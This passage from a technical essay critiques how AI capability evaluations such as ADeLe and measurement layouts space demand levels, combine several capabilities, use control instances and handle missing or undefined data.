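| 4 | High | 1 in 1,000 | Undergraduate |
| 5 | Very high | 1 in 10,000 | Graduate |

Zhou and colleagues call these ratio scales, partly because the scales have a true zero, where a question makes no demand of that kind. This is a stronger claim than the success curve needs. The rule of thumb does not produce this zero, because extending it down to level 0 would predict ten correct answers per person. The zero was chosen separately, and nothing fixes its distance from level 1.

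The researchers also argue that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3 because doubling the demand halves the log odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). This is incompatible with the success curve they fit, on which the log odds are proportional to the margin, or ability minus demand. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so its margin is 2.3 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 4, and doubling the demand cuts its log odds to about an eighth. If the log odds halved with every doubling, they would also never reach zero, so no system would ever fall to even odds, whereas on the curve a system does so when demand equals its ability.

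This does little harm to the ability estimates, because the curve requires only equal steps. The argument that the steps are equal rests on the tenfold rule that guided the rubrics. The rule is sensible, but a tenfold drop in the number of people who can answer may not add the same difficulty for a machine at every level. The researchers considered calibrating some scales by building questions with more and more reasoning steps, but decided against it because the scales would not have been comparable with one another.

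They also point out that researchers commonly treat ordinal scales with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales. Common practice is a weak defence, since critics object to the practice itself. Uher (2023), in *What's wrong with rating scales?*, asks what scientific foundation such scales have.

### What agreement between raters shows

There is better evidence that people can apply the rubrics. Zhou and colleagues drew 50 questions for each demand, 900 in all, and each question was rated by three of five raters, all of them authors of the paper. When ratings differed by two levels or more, the group discussed the question until they agreed. They settled smaller differences by majority vote. Before these discussions, agreement among the raters ranged from 0.70 for knowledge of social science to 0.91 for several demands, including attention. Agreement between the final human ratings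 and GPT-4o's ranged from 0.75 for applied science to 0.94 for natural science and verbal expression.

The index, r_WG, compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected if raters chose levels at random. On a six-level scale, two raters who always chose neighbouring levels would score about 0.83 by the standard formula. An average of 0.86 therefore shows that the ratings are close, but not that they are usually the same. Under the researchers' rule, a difference of one level means a tenfold difference in how many people can answer.

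The raters' explanations for their disagreements included unfamiliar English terms, gaps in their own knowledge, cultural differences and tiredness. Rating 50 questions on a single rubric usually took them 30 minutes to an hour.

Even close agreement among raters cannot show that the steps on a scale are equal. Geologists agree that topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10 on the Mohs scale of hardness, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, while diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

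Language models' results are better evidence that the levels are in the right order. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues report that S-shaped curves fit the success rates well for most demands across the 15 models. Spatial reasoning is the main exception, which they attribute to a shortage of easy questions. The fits are also worse for Davinci-002 and Babbage-002, two older models that often repeated the question instead of answering it. The levels were written with people in mind, and models can solve hard mathematics problems yet make mistakes in basic arithmetic, so it was not obvious that their success would fall as demand rose.

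A good fit is much weaker evidence about the spacing between levels. The natural science curve is based on questions at only four levels, from 2 to 5. An S-shaped curve with an adjustable position and steepness can pass close to four falling points even if the true steps between levels are somewhat unequal.

### A spacing assumption at work

In the workplace study, Prunty and colleagues explicitly assume that a demand at level *d* has a difficulty of e^*d*, so each level is about 2.7 times as difficult as the one below. They call difficulty a ratio-scale quantity. The model then takes logarithms of both capability and difficulty, which turns e^*d* back into *d*, so in practice they are making the familiar assumption that levels 0 to 5 are equally spaced.

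Suppose a system has a capability of 3 on the logarithmic scale, the questions require only this capability, and the model's constant is zero. The margin is then 1 at level 2, 0 at level 3 and −1 at level 4. Now suppose the three levels are in the right order but should be at 1, 3 and 3.5.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position with equal steps | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Chance of success | 73% | 50% | 27% |
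| Position with unequal steps | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Chance of success | 88% | 50% | 38% |

The system still does best at level 2 and worst at level 4, but its predicted chances differ. The effect is larger when a tester works backwards from results to estimate capability. Suppose a system passes 73 percent of level 2 questions and has not tried any others. With equal steps, its capability is 3, and the tester should expect it to pass 50 percent of level 3 questions. With unequal steps, its capability is 2, and the tester should expect 27 percent.

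The unequal steps also change comparisons of progress. Suppose one system improves from even odds at level 2 to even odds at level 3, while another improves from even odds at level 3 to even odds at level 4. With equal steps, both have become 2.7 times as capable. With the unequal steps, the first has become 7.4 times as capable and the second only 1.6 times.

Prunty and colleagues note that, with results from many systems, they could estimate the factor of 2.7 instead of fixing it. Estimating it would stretch or shrink all the steps together, but it would not show whether one step is larger than another.

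They also avoid assuming that level 4 on the rubric for working memory is as demanding as level 4 on the one for theory of mind. Yet their main finding, that the systems are strong on facts and weak on objects, compares scores from different rubrics. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6.25 for semantic memory and 0.27 for object permanence. If level 3 on one rubric is much harder to reach than level 3 on the other, the rubrics account for some of that gap. Comparing two systems on the same capability is safer, because both are scored against the same levels.

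### Averaging levels

Two further steps in the workplace study assume more than an ordered scale. The researchers averaged the ratings of GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, and averaged the levels of capabilities they merged.

Suppose that two models rate question A at level 3, while one rates question B at level 2 and the other rates it at level 4. Both questions average 3, but this tie depends on the levels being evenly spaced. If levels 2, 3 and 4 belong at 1, 3 and 3.5, question A still averages 3, but question B averages 2.25.

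Such disagreements are common enough to matter. For each of the 16 capabilities that the researchers kept, the two models were within one level of each other on at least 74 percent of questions, but this is weak evidence of agreement because most of the ratings are bunched together. After merging, for example, 97 percent of questions are at level 1 or 2 for language, so even careless raters would seldom be far apart. The two capabilities that the researchers dropped, prospective memory and attention with inhibitory control, had rank correlations of 0.09 or less. GPT-4o also gave higher ratings than Gemini for cognitive flexibility and lower ones for semantic memory. Averaging the ratings is a reasonable way to reduce the effect of these differences, provided that the levels are equally spaced.

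Merging capabilities by averaging their demand levels also requires the levels to be comparable across capabilities, which Prunty and colleagues say they do not assume. For example, a question with a demand of 4 on working memory and 0 on flexibility gets the same average as one with a demand of 2 on both.

Economists have had a similar dispute about surveys of happiness. *A Happy Probability* (2024) explains that researchers may add and average people's scores out of ten if the scores are cardinal, meaning that they measure amounts. If the scores only rank feelings, the sums and averages have no clear meaning. In *Measuring the unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur found experimentally that people's use of survey scales departed only mildly from equal steps. They also recalculated more than 30,000 published estimates, varying the assumed spacing between scale points. Effects rarely switched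 between positive and negative, but their relative sizes became unreliable with even modest departures from equal steps.

The lesson from surveys of feelings probably also applies to ratings of test questions, though the two differ. If the steps on a scale are moderately unequal, a finding that one system is ahead of another on planning is likely to hold, but a finding that its lead is twice as large on planning as on language may not.

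### Michell's objection

Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, thinks there is a more basic problem than the spacing of levels. In *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997), he argued that scientists have to find out whether an attribute is a quantity before they build an instrument to measure it. In his view, psychologists built the instruments and assumed that the attributes were quantities.

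Anyone can show that lengths add by laying rods end to end, since two one-metre rods match one two-metre rod. Nobody can combine feats of reasoning this way. Ten easy sums, for example, do not amount to one hard mathematics problem.

Michell also argued that an attribute can have an order without being a quantity, because the differences between neighbouring levels may be differences in kind. On the infant scale, overcoming the A-not-B error may require self-restraint, while following unseen moves requires inference. Asking which step is larger may be like asking whether learning to swim is a larger step than learning to read. The numbers 4, 5 and 6 would then show only the order of the levels, and subtracting them would be meaningless.

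The objection has force because the assumption is testable. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how in *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964), using only the order of the results. Here are invented success rates for three systems on three kinds of task:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 65% | 35% |
| System B | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| System C | 50% | 28% | 10% |

The systems and tasks are consistently ordered: system A always does better than B, B always does better than C, and every system does worse as the tasks get harder. But if pass rates rise with capability minus demand, no set of capabilities and demands can produce this table, however the levels are spaced. System A does better on medium tasks than B does on easy ones, so A's lead over B must be larger than the step from easy to medium. System B does better on hard tasks than C does on medium ones,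 so B's lead over C must be larger than the step from medium to hard. A's lead over C must therefore be larger than the step from easy to hard, which means A should do better on hard tasks than C does on easy ones. In the table, however, A passes 35 percent of the hard tasks and C passes 50 percent of the easy ones.

### Replies from Rasch measurement and from prediction

One reply comes from followers of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who set out his model in *Probabilistic Models for Some Intelligence and Attainment Tests* (1960). It uses the success curve of item response theory but gives every question the same steepness. If systems A and B have abilities θ_A and θ_B, and a question has difficulty *b*, the difference between their log odds is

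(θ_A − *b*) − (θ_B − *b*) = θ_A − θ_B

Because the difficulty cancels out, System A's lead over B should be the same on easy questions as on hard ones, and a tester can check whether it is. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) argued that data that fit the Rasch model pass a version of Luce and Tukey's test. Rasch's followers therefore treat good fit as the evidence of quantity that Michell demands.

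Michell has replied that this evidence depends strangely on error. If systems passed every question below their level and failed every question above it, the results would show the order of the questions but not the distances between them. In the Rasch model, the distances come from how often systems fail questions they should pass or pass questions they should fail. If better testing removed these errors, the measurement would become less informative, whereas a measurement of length becomes more informative as error falls. Rasch's followers can answer that the variation is part of how the system behaves and not a fault of the test. That is plausible for a language model that answers the same question differently on different attempts, but less so when the variation comes from mixing questions that differ in unrecorded ways. Testers can also make the check easier to pass by dropping every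 question that fits the model badly.

The predictive success of demand ratings is good evidence that their levels are ordered in a useful way, but it is no evidence that the steps between levels are equal. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the ratings predicted the successes of language models better than a fine-tuned Llama did, which would be odd if they had no relation to anything real. However, Zhou and colleagues made these predictions with a random forest, whose decision trees split only on whether a demand is above or below some level. Respacing the levels without changing their order would leave these splits, and so the predictions, the same.

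Measurement layouts depend on spacing, so their predictions could provide that evidence. Burden and colleagues compared their layouts' predictions with those based on each agent's average success rate, but a badly spaced scale can also beat that baseline. A better test would fit the same layout with several different spacings and use each version to predict results at levels left out of the fitting. If equal steps consistently predicted best for very different kinds of systems, that would count strongly against Michell. Finding that one system's lead over another, in log odds, is the same at level 2 as at level 5 would also count strongly against Michell.

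Michell's position would be stronger if success rates on many carefully built tasks kept producing tables like the invented one above, beyond what chance can explain. It would also be stronger if the best spacing for one family of models were wrong for the next, because the spacing would then describe those models and not the tasks. If every reasonable spacing predicted equally well, the dispute would remain unsettled, but testers would have no reason to prefer equal steps.

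ADeLe already has much of what these tests require, with 15 models and thousands of rated questions for some demands. In the meantime, a tester can publish the success rate at each level, which requires only that the levels are in the right order. A tester who also reports a margin or an average can recalculate it with the levels moved a little closer together or farther apart, as Kaiser and Lepinteur did for the surveys, and keep only the conclusions that still hold.

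## How several capabilities combine in a single test instance

To fetch a hidden reward, an agent has to see the reward, remember it, expect it to still exist once it is out of sight, and find a way to it. A failure could come from a lack of any of these capabilities, so even a perfectly spaced scale for memory would not explain it. To learn about any one capability from a pass or a failure, a tester has to assume something about how they work together.

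### Capabilities that depend on one another

In a hierarchy such as CHC theory, each narrow ability belongs to one broad ability, and a test usually counts towards one ability. A tester who classified the hidden-reward task as a test of object permanence would treat every failure as evidence that the agent lacks object permanence, even when the agent ran into lava on the way to the reward.

Some capabilities depend on one another in ways that do not form a strict hierarchy, which Burden and colleagues call heterarchical relations. Object permanence relies on memory and a sense of space, and navigation also relies on a sense of space. Navigation affects how much memory the task requires, because an agent that takes a roundabout route has to remember the reward for longer.

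A measurement layout can represent some of this with arrows between capabilities. The layout for the object permanence battery has an arrow from memory to object permanence, but it leaves out the effect of a slow route on memory because it treats the time a reward is hidden as a fixed property of the instance.

For a hidden reward, and leaving out noise and the left-right bias, the layout's formula is

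P(success) = (memory × tracking) × (flat ground × ramps × platforms × lava) × vision

Each word stands for the probability that the agent copes with that part of the task. "Tracking" is the part that depends on object permanence ability. The first bracket is object permanence performance and the second is navigation performance. An agent with a 90 percent chance of coping with each of the seven parts would pass the whole task only 48 percent of the time.

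The brackets don't change the product, so the predicted pass rate is the same whether memory is a component of object permanence or a separate requirement alongside it. We therefore can't tell from pass rates alone which description is right.

In the 2023 blind test, one invented agent had a weak memory by design. The layout detected this, but it also estimated the agent's object permanence at only 28 (standard deviation 0.4) on a scale that ends at 48.4. Burden and colleagues attribute the low estimate to the layout's assumption that object permanence requires memory.

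### Rules for combining capabilities

Multiplication suits *non-compensatory* capabilities, which a task needs all at once. If a navigation task requires sight and movement, an agent that lacks either will fail, however strong its other capabilities are. Other capabilities are *compensatory*, meaning that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Prunty and colleagues give the example of a person who is bad at remembering to do things later but gets by with careful planning.

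The main rules differ in what they do with the margins, *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, on the *n* capabilities that an instance requires. With σ for the success curve:

Product: P = σ(m₁) × σ(m₂) × … × σ(mₙ)

Average: P = σ((m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n)

Weakest link: P = σ(the smallest margin)

Soft minimum: P = σ(−(1/τ) × log((e^(−τm₁) + e^(−τm₂) + … + e^(−τmₙ)) / n))

Prunty and colleagues use the soft minimum because it covers the whole range between averaging and the weakest link. The rule approaches the average as τ, which they call the temperature, approaches 0, and it approaches the weakest link as τ grows. The examples below leave out the constant in their model.

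Suppose a system has a memory of 5 and a navigation ability of 2, and an instance demands level 3 of each. The margins are +2 and −1. Their average is 0.5, which gives a 62 percent chance of success. Using only the weakest link, navigation, gives 27 percent. For the soft minimum at a temperature of 1, the two exponentials are e^(−2), or 0.14, and e^1, or 2.72. Their average is 1.43, and the negative logarithm of that is the combined margin, −0.36, which gives a 41 percent chance. The shortfall in navigation counts for more than the surplus in memory because the exponential grows quickly.

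The rules also differ in what happens when an instance makes further demands that the system easily meets:

| | Navigation only (−1) | Navigation (−1) and memory (+2) | Navigation (−1) and four others (+2 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27% | 62% | 80% |
| Soft minimum, temperature 1 | 27% | 41% | 61% |
| Weakest link | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Product | 27% | 24% | 16% |

Under the average and the soft minimum, the system becomes more likely to pass as the instance requires more of it. This makes sense if the system can use its other strengths in place of navigation. If it can't, an extra requirement should never make a task easier. This problem affects the workplace study, which uses the soft minimum at a temperature of 1. Every instance in its battery requires some language, nearly always at a low level, so a system with strong language gets some credit for it on every instance.

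The product has the opposite fault of lowering the prediction for every additional demand, even one the system meets easily, because the success curve never quite reaches 100 percent. A tester who splits navigation into four parts will therefore predict more failures than one who treats it as a single capability, unless the estimates rise to compensate.

### Capabilities that always appear together

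Suppose every instance in a battery demands equal levels of memory and object permanence. One system has memory at level 5 and object permanence at level 1, and another has the reverse. All four rules treat the two margins alike, so they predict identical results for the two systems on every instance. More instances of the same kind would not distinguish the systems, so the two capabilities are not *identifiable* in the statistical sense.

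Averaging loses even more information. A third system with 3 for each capability would also get the same predictions, because averaging uses only the total. The product rule would distinguish this system from the two uneven ones. At a demand of 3, the third system would pass 25 percent of the time and the uneven systems about 10 percent.

It might seem that a tester could solve the problem by varying the two demands separately. Under averaging this does not work, because the combined margin is

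(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

The capabilities and the demands are separate terms in the combined margin. Raising the memory demand from 1 to 4 therefore lowers the margin by the same amount whether the system's memory is strong or weak, so the drop in performance can't be used to measure its memory. Only instances that require no memory at all make that possible. Under the other rules, a high memory demand hurts a system with weak memory more, so varying the demand level does help measure memory.

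### A recovery test with simulated systems

Prunty and colleagues used their 20 simulated systems to choose the temperature. They ran the recovery test at five temperatures, each time adjusting the constant so that the systems passed 60 percent of instances on average. The table gives the correlation between true and estimated capabilities at three of the temperatures.

| | Instances that require it | Temperature 0 (average) | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
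|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and control | 100% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Language | 100% | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Semantic memory | 99% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Planning and simulation | 94% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Episodic memory | 50% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
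| Mean | | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Worst | | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

With averaging, recovery is worst for the three capabilities that almost every instance requires, as expected from the formula above. If a tester knows only the sum of two unrelated capabilities and splits it evenly, each estimate has a correlation of 0.71 with the true value. With three capabilities, the correlation is 0.58. The observed correlations of 0.61, 0.67 and 0.73 are close to this range.

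The researchers chose a temperature of 1 because it gives the best recovery of the worst-recovered capability. The choice between 1 and 2 depends on a difference of 0.04 in one correlation among 20 systems, so they could easily have ended up choosing 2.

A larger problem is that the simulated systems in each column always followed the rule that the column's analysis assumed. The columns show that capabilities would be easier to measure if systems behaved more like a weakest link, but they are no evidence that real systems do.

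Assuming the wrong rule can badly distort a profile. Take the system with a memory of 5 and a navigation ability of 2, and suppose that its capabilities average out, so it passes 62 percent of instances that demand level 3 of each. Four testers who already know its memory could each assume a different rule and fit this pass rate perfectly, but their estimates of its navigation would differ. The tester who assumes averaging would correctly estimate it at 2, while the estimate would be 2.9 with the soft minimum at temperature 1, 3.5 with the weakest link, and 3.9 with the product.

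A better test would simulate systems under one rule and analyse them under another, to see which conclusions still hold. Prunty and colleagues varied a related assumption at a later stage, when they combined each finished profile with the needs of a job. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for 17 of the 18 work activities across rules ranging from those that emphasise the weakest capability to those that emphasise the strongest. This supports the ranking, but all these comparisons started from profiles estimated at temperature 1.

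### Evidence from real language models

Zhou and colleagues tested several combination rules on the actual results of their 15 models. For each question, they used the success curve to convert a model's 18 margins into 18 probabilities, and included the chance of guessing the answer as a nineteenth. They then combined the 19 probabilities using a generalised mean, the formula behind Fourati's measure of AGI.

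The average scored 0.741, the geometric mean 0.738, and a power mean with an exponent of 0.25, which is a mean between those two types, 0.757. These scores are on the same scale as those of ADeLe's other predictors, where guessing gives 0.5. The geometric mean of 19 numbers ranks questions in the same order as their product, so the product would also have scored 0.738.

The differences are small, and the treatment of guessing makes them harder to interpret. A question that nobody could guess has zero as its nineteenth number, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however able the model is. The weak result for the geometric mean may reflect these zeros more than how abilities combine.

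Comparing two more flexible predictors, logistic regression and the random forest behind ADeLe's main results, is more informative. Logistic regression adds up the demands with a fixed weight for each, so a low demand of one kind can always offset a high demand of another. In the random forest, the effect of one demand can depend on the others.

| Questions to predict | Logistic regression | Random forest |
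|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.801 | 0.839 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.781 | 0.810 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.710 | 0.747 |

The forest's advantage suggests that demands interact, but a forest can also do better when a single demand has an uneven effect, for instance when the step from level 3 to level 4 matters more than the others. Adding interactions to the regression one at a time would distinguish these explanations. For now, simple addition predicts quite well, and nobody has shown which of the other rules real models follow.

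### Control instances

The most direct remedy is to build a second version of an instance that removes one demand and keeps everything else the same. Voudouris and colleagues did this in a 2024 study with 30 children and agents trained by two learning algorithms. One, Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), learns directly which actions lead to reward. The other, Dreamer-v3, also learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict what will happen next.

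They trained five versions of each. The third practised on all the basic tasks and all the controls, where the reward is in view, but never on the tests, where it is hidden. The fourth practised on the basic tasks, 300 controls and 300 tests. The table shows how often some of the participants succeeded on the controls and on the tests.

| | Cup, in view | Cup, hidden | Grid, in view | Grid, hidden | Chick, in view | Chick, hidden |
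|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 13% | 7% | 9% | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| Memoryless agent | 42% | 11% | 58% | 4% | 68% | 49% |
| PPO, version 3 | 6% | 0% | 37% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| Dreamer, version 3 | 1% | 0% | 70% | 6% | 41% | 21% |
| Dreamer, version 4 | 6% | 7% | 21% | 6% | 27% | 25% |
| Children | 47% | 61% | 71% | 69% | 71% | 68% |

The third Dreamer agent failed every cup test, but it also failed 99 percent of the control cup tasks, in which the reward stayed in view. Agents that acted at random did better. Something about the cup task other than the need for object permanence made the agent fail, so its failures there are almost no evidence about object permanence. Without the controls, they would have looked like strong evidence that the agent lacked it.

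If the product rule holds, a tester can divide the hidden pass rate by the visible one to cancel out navigation and vision, leaving the part of performance that depends on memory and object permanence. In the grid task, this ratio is 0.98 for the children and 0.08 for the third Dreamer agent. But in the chick task, it is 0.71 for the memoryless agent, which has no object permanence by design, and only 0.53 for Dreamer. Dividing by the visible pass rate doesn't correct for agents that pass the hidden version by some other route.

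A small gap between test and control can also mislead. The fourth Dreamer agent performed about the same on both versions of the chick task, but it had practised on hidden rewards, and it failed about three-quarters of each version.

Controls need to match the test closely. The third Dreamer agent passed only 18 percent of the basic tasks, fewer than agents acting at random, although its training had included them. A tester who took those tasks as a general measure of navigation would have expected it to do badly in the grid, but it reached 70 percent of visible rewards there. The layout's navigation category may cover several skills that do not transfer well between arenas.

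These controls don't separate memory from object permanence, because the agent needs both when the reward is hidden and neither when it is visible. To separate them, a tester could add instances in which a light briefly marks one of the holes and a reward appears there later. The agent would have to remember a place without having to understand that a hidden object still exists.

### Merging capabilities and selecting questions

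Controls are easy to make in a virtual arena but much harder for exam questions, because removing the need for verbal comprehension from a written question without changing the rest is difficult. Researchers who work with existing benchmarks therefore either report fewer capabilities or use only some of the questions.

Prunty and colleagues merged 16 capabilities into eight, using a correlation of about 0.5 between demands as the cut-off. They point out that merged capabilities need not be similar in nature. The battery's tests may tend to require them together, and a different battery might have kept them separate.

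Merging did not remove the problem entirely. For each of the six real systems, the analysis produces a range of plausible profiles. Across these profiles, the absolute correlation between the estimates for object permanence and another capability was still 0.73, while none involving social cognition exceeded 0.23. To some extent, the data would therefore allow a different object permanence estimate if another estimate changed with it.

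Merging capabilities makes the explanation less specific. When the researchers matched systems to jobs, they gave every capability in a merged group the same level. An employer who needs good working memory and one who needs flexible thinking would get the same number, although a system could be good at one of these abilities and bad at the other.

Merging dimensions made prediction only slightly worse. When Zhou and colleagues reduced their 19 dimensions to 11 broader ones, the forest's score dropped from 0.839 to 0.825 on familiar tasks and from 0.747 to 0.745 on new benchmarks. Where they merged several demands, they kept the highest instead of the average, which fits better with the idea that a question is as hard as its hardest part.

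For their ability profiles, Zhou and colleagues selected questions instead. To test scientific knowledge, for example, they kept only the questions that demand no other ability at a higher level. This rule is a compromise, because questions that demand only scientific knowledge hardly exist, and covering every combination of levels on 19 dimensions with six levels each would take 6¹⁹ questions, or about 600 trillion.

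For example, one question about a population is rated 2 for identifying relevant information and no higher for any other demand, so it counts towards the curve for that ability at level 2. Another question, about a 58-year-old man, has the same rating for identifying relevant information but requires level 5 knowledge of applied science. A model that fails it probably lacks that knowledge, so the researchers leave the question out of the curve.

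The selection still admits questions in which two demands tie. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in both science and logic, and every science question in the battery demands equal amounts of the two. If the model needs both to answer correctly, its chance of success at demand d is σ(4 − d)², which falls to 50 percent at a demand of 3.1. The curve would then put its scientific knowledge at 3.1 instead of 4. A battery whose science questions demanded less logic would give a higher estimate for the same model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their selection makes the results depend on how demands occur together in the battery. This dependence weakens their claim that an ability does not depend on the choice of questions.

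### All skills or any skill

Educational testers use cognitive diagnosis models for questions that require several skills. These models treat each skill as something a student either has or lacks. They rely on a *Q-matrix*, a table with a row for each question and a column for each skill, with a 1 where the question requires the skill and a 0 elsewhere. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) traces the idea to work by Tatsuoka in 1983 and identifies the slow construction of the table by hand as the main obstacle to using these models widely.

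The best-known version, DINA, follows an "all skills needed" rule. Write α = 1 for a skill the student has and 0 for one the student lacks, and *q* for the entry in the Q-matrix. Then

η = α₁^q₁ × α₂^q₂ × … × αₖ^qₖ

P(success) = c^η × g^(1 − η)

A skill that the question does not require has *q* = 0, and anything to the power of 0 counts as 1 here, so it drops out. The result, η, is 1 if the student has every required skill and 0 otherwise. If η is 1, the chance of a correct answer is *c*, which is a little below 1 because people slip. If η is 0, the student still has a chance *g* of answering correctly. A related model, DINO, treats any one of the required skills as sufficient, and a more general one, G-DINA, allows a separate success rate for every combination of required skills.

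Here are invented success rates for a question that involves memory and object permanence:

| Skills the system has | DINA | DINO | G-DINA (one possibility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Memory only | 20% | 90% | 40% |
| Object permanence only | 20% | 90% | 25% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 20% |

These models have no levels, so they avoid the problem of unequal steps between levels. The lack of levels also makes them crude, since a system that can remember two objects and one that can remember ten may both count as having a memory.

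Heterarchy also causes trouble under DINA, where a tester can distinguish every possible profile only if each skill has at least one question that requires it alone. If object permanence always requires memory, no such question can exist for it, and a system without memory will fail every object permanence question whether or not it has object permanence. The tester can make the remaining profiles distinguishable by ruling out "object permanence without memory", but that assumes the dependence that the test might have been meant to investigate.

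Researchers have recently begun to use these models on AI. *From Scores to Skills* (2025) evaluates financial language models with a Q-matrix defined by experts. *SkillEval* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini build the matrix by naming two to four skills for each question. For 9,523 questions, it produced 13,276 different skill descriptions, with an average of 2.9 skills per question. Using only the most important skill for each question gave the diagnostic model too little information, which again suggests that "one test, one ability" describes benchmarks poorly.

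Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, applied DINA to the results of 2,765 models on 903 competition-style mathematics problems. They used a language model to turn each problem and its solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorted the problems by these lists into 28 groups, one for each skill. They then revised the matrix based on the models' results, confirming some assignments, adding a second, procedural skill to other problems, and moving others to a different skill. With 28 skills there are about 268 million possible profiles, too many for the usual methods, so they developed a faster one that estimates the profiles and the matrix together.

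Liu and colleagues chose the "all skills needed" rule because difficult mathematics problems usually take several steps, and an error in any step makes the answer wrong. The rule is reasonable for mathematics, but they assumed it without comparing it with the alternatives. Their method is population-based, so adding new models could change the matrix and the older models' profiles.

Other versions learn more of the rule from the data. *Beyond Scores* (2026) describes one that keeps the Q-matrix but uses a neural network to learn how skills interact. G-DINA would be easier to interpret. With results from thousands of models, researchers could estimate the success rate for each combination of skills on a problem and see whether models that lack one skill do as badly as those that lack both, or nearly as well as those that have both.

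## What to do when a dimension is undefined or unrecorded

In a Q-matrix, a 0 means that a question does not require a skill, and the skill drops out of the calculation. A tester who records properties such as screen colour needs an equally clear way to handle gaps. Burden and colleagues say that undefined dimensions introduce "missingness", but this word can refer to four different problems:

| What is missing | Example | Is there a true value? |
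|---|---|---|
| A dimension that does not apply | The screen colour of an arena with no screen | No |
| A value that nobody annotated | A rating model gives no valid level for a question | Yes |
| A dimension that nobody recorded | The type of task, in the layout for the object permanence battery | Yes, for every instance |
| A result | A system never attempts an instance | Only if it makes the attempt |

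Statisticians usually classify missing data by why it is missing, following Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Values are "missing completely at random" if the gaps are unrelated to any of the data, as when a disk error wipes a few entries. They are "missing at random" if the gaps depend only on values the researcher has. They are "missing not at random" if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, as when people with high incomes refuse to state them.

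These categories work well for missing annotations. Prunty and colleagues removed 41 of their 19,576 instances because one of the two rating models had returned an invalid or missing rating. Removing these instances does no harm if the failures were random, but it makes the battery slightly easier if the models failed mostly on very demanding questions. Either way, a system's pass rate can't change by more than about 0.2 percentage points, because only 0.2 percent of the instances were removed.

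The categories also apply to missing results. Prunty and colleagues leave unattempted instances out of the calculation. This is safe if a tester skips instances at random or gives hard questions only to systems that have passed easier ones, but not if a system declines the questions it would fail. Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions at level 4, gets 45 right and declines the other 40. Ignoring the refusals gives a pass rate of 75 percent and a capability of 5.1 on the success curve, while counting them as failures gives 45 percent and 3.8. The tester has to decide before looking at the results whether declining counts as failing.

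Rubin's categories of missing data do not fit a dimension that does not apply. For example, screen colour is undefined exactly when an arena has no screen. The tester knows which arenas have no screen, so the gaps look "missing at random". The usual remedy, estimating the missing values from similar arenas, would then assign colours to screens that don't exist.

The categories are also misleading for a dimension that nobody recorded. Its values are missing for every instance, regardless of what those values would have been, so they formally count as "missing completely at random". This is normally the least harmful category, but an unrecorded dimension can lead a tester to blame the wrong capability.

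### Dropping rows and filling in zeros

The simplest way to handle an undefined dimension is to drop every instance where it is undefined. In the object permanence battery, this would remove the arenas with no screen, including many of the controls in which the reward stays in view.

Suppose one agent always keeps track of hidden rewards but reaches only half of the rewards it goes for. Another reaches every reward it goes for but keeps track of only half of the hidden ones. Both pass 50 percent of the hidden-reward instances, so a tester can't tell them apart without the controls. On the controls, the first agent still passes 50 percent, while the second passes them all.

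Filling the gaps with zeros would keep the controls but record "no screen" as "black screen". Burden and colleagues describe screen colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255, and 0 for all three is black. If an agent passes 90 percent of instances with no screen and 20 percent of those with a black one, and there are equally many of each, the table would show a 55 percent pass rate for black screens. Filling in the average colour would likewise confuse having no screen with having a screen of that colour.

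Zero is the right entry for some dimensions because it is a real measurement. For example, when nothing hides the reward, it is out of sight for 0 seconds.

A zero can also hide a real value. In the workplace study, employees picked the five most important capabilities for each activity and divided 100 points among them. Prunty and colleagues gave every capability an employee didn't pick a zero before averaging. This stops a capability that only a few people picked from looking important to everyone, but it treats a person's sixth choice as irrelevant. Employees seldom picked object permanence or metacognition, and the researchers suggest that people may not notice they are using them.

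### Presence switches

A better approach is to record whether a feature is present and let its other properties matter only when it is. For lava, ramps and platforms, Burden and colleagues use the formula

performance = 1 − (1 − *a*) × *b*

where *a* is the agent's ability to cope with the feature, and *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. An agent with a lava ability of 0.08 has a performance of 1 − 0.92 × 1 = 0.08 in an arena with lava. Without lava, its performance is 1 − 0.92 × 0 = 1. The layout multiplies the performances together, so a 1 leaves the predicted chance of success unchanged.

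The switch also prevents irrelevant results from affecting the estimate of *a*. In an arena without lava, the predicted chance of success is the same whatever the lava ability is, so neither a pass nor a failure is evidence about it. If a battery contained no lava, every lava ability from 0 to 1 would remain equally likely, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Reporting only the average would make an untested ability look mediocre.

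The same idea works for screen colour. A bias changes the margin by addition, so the value that leaves everything unchanged is 0 instead of 1:

colour effect = bias × greenness × screen present

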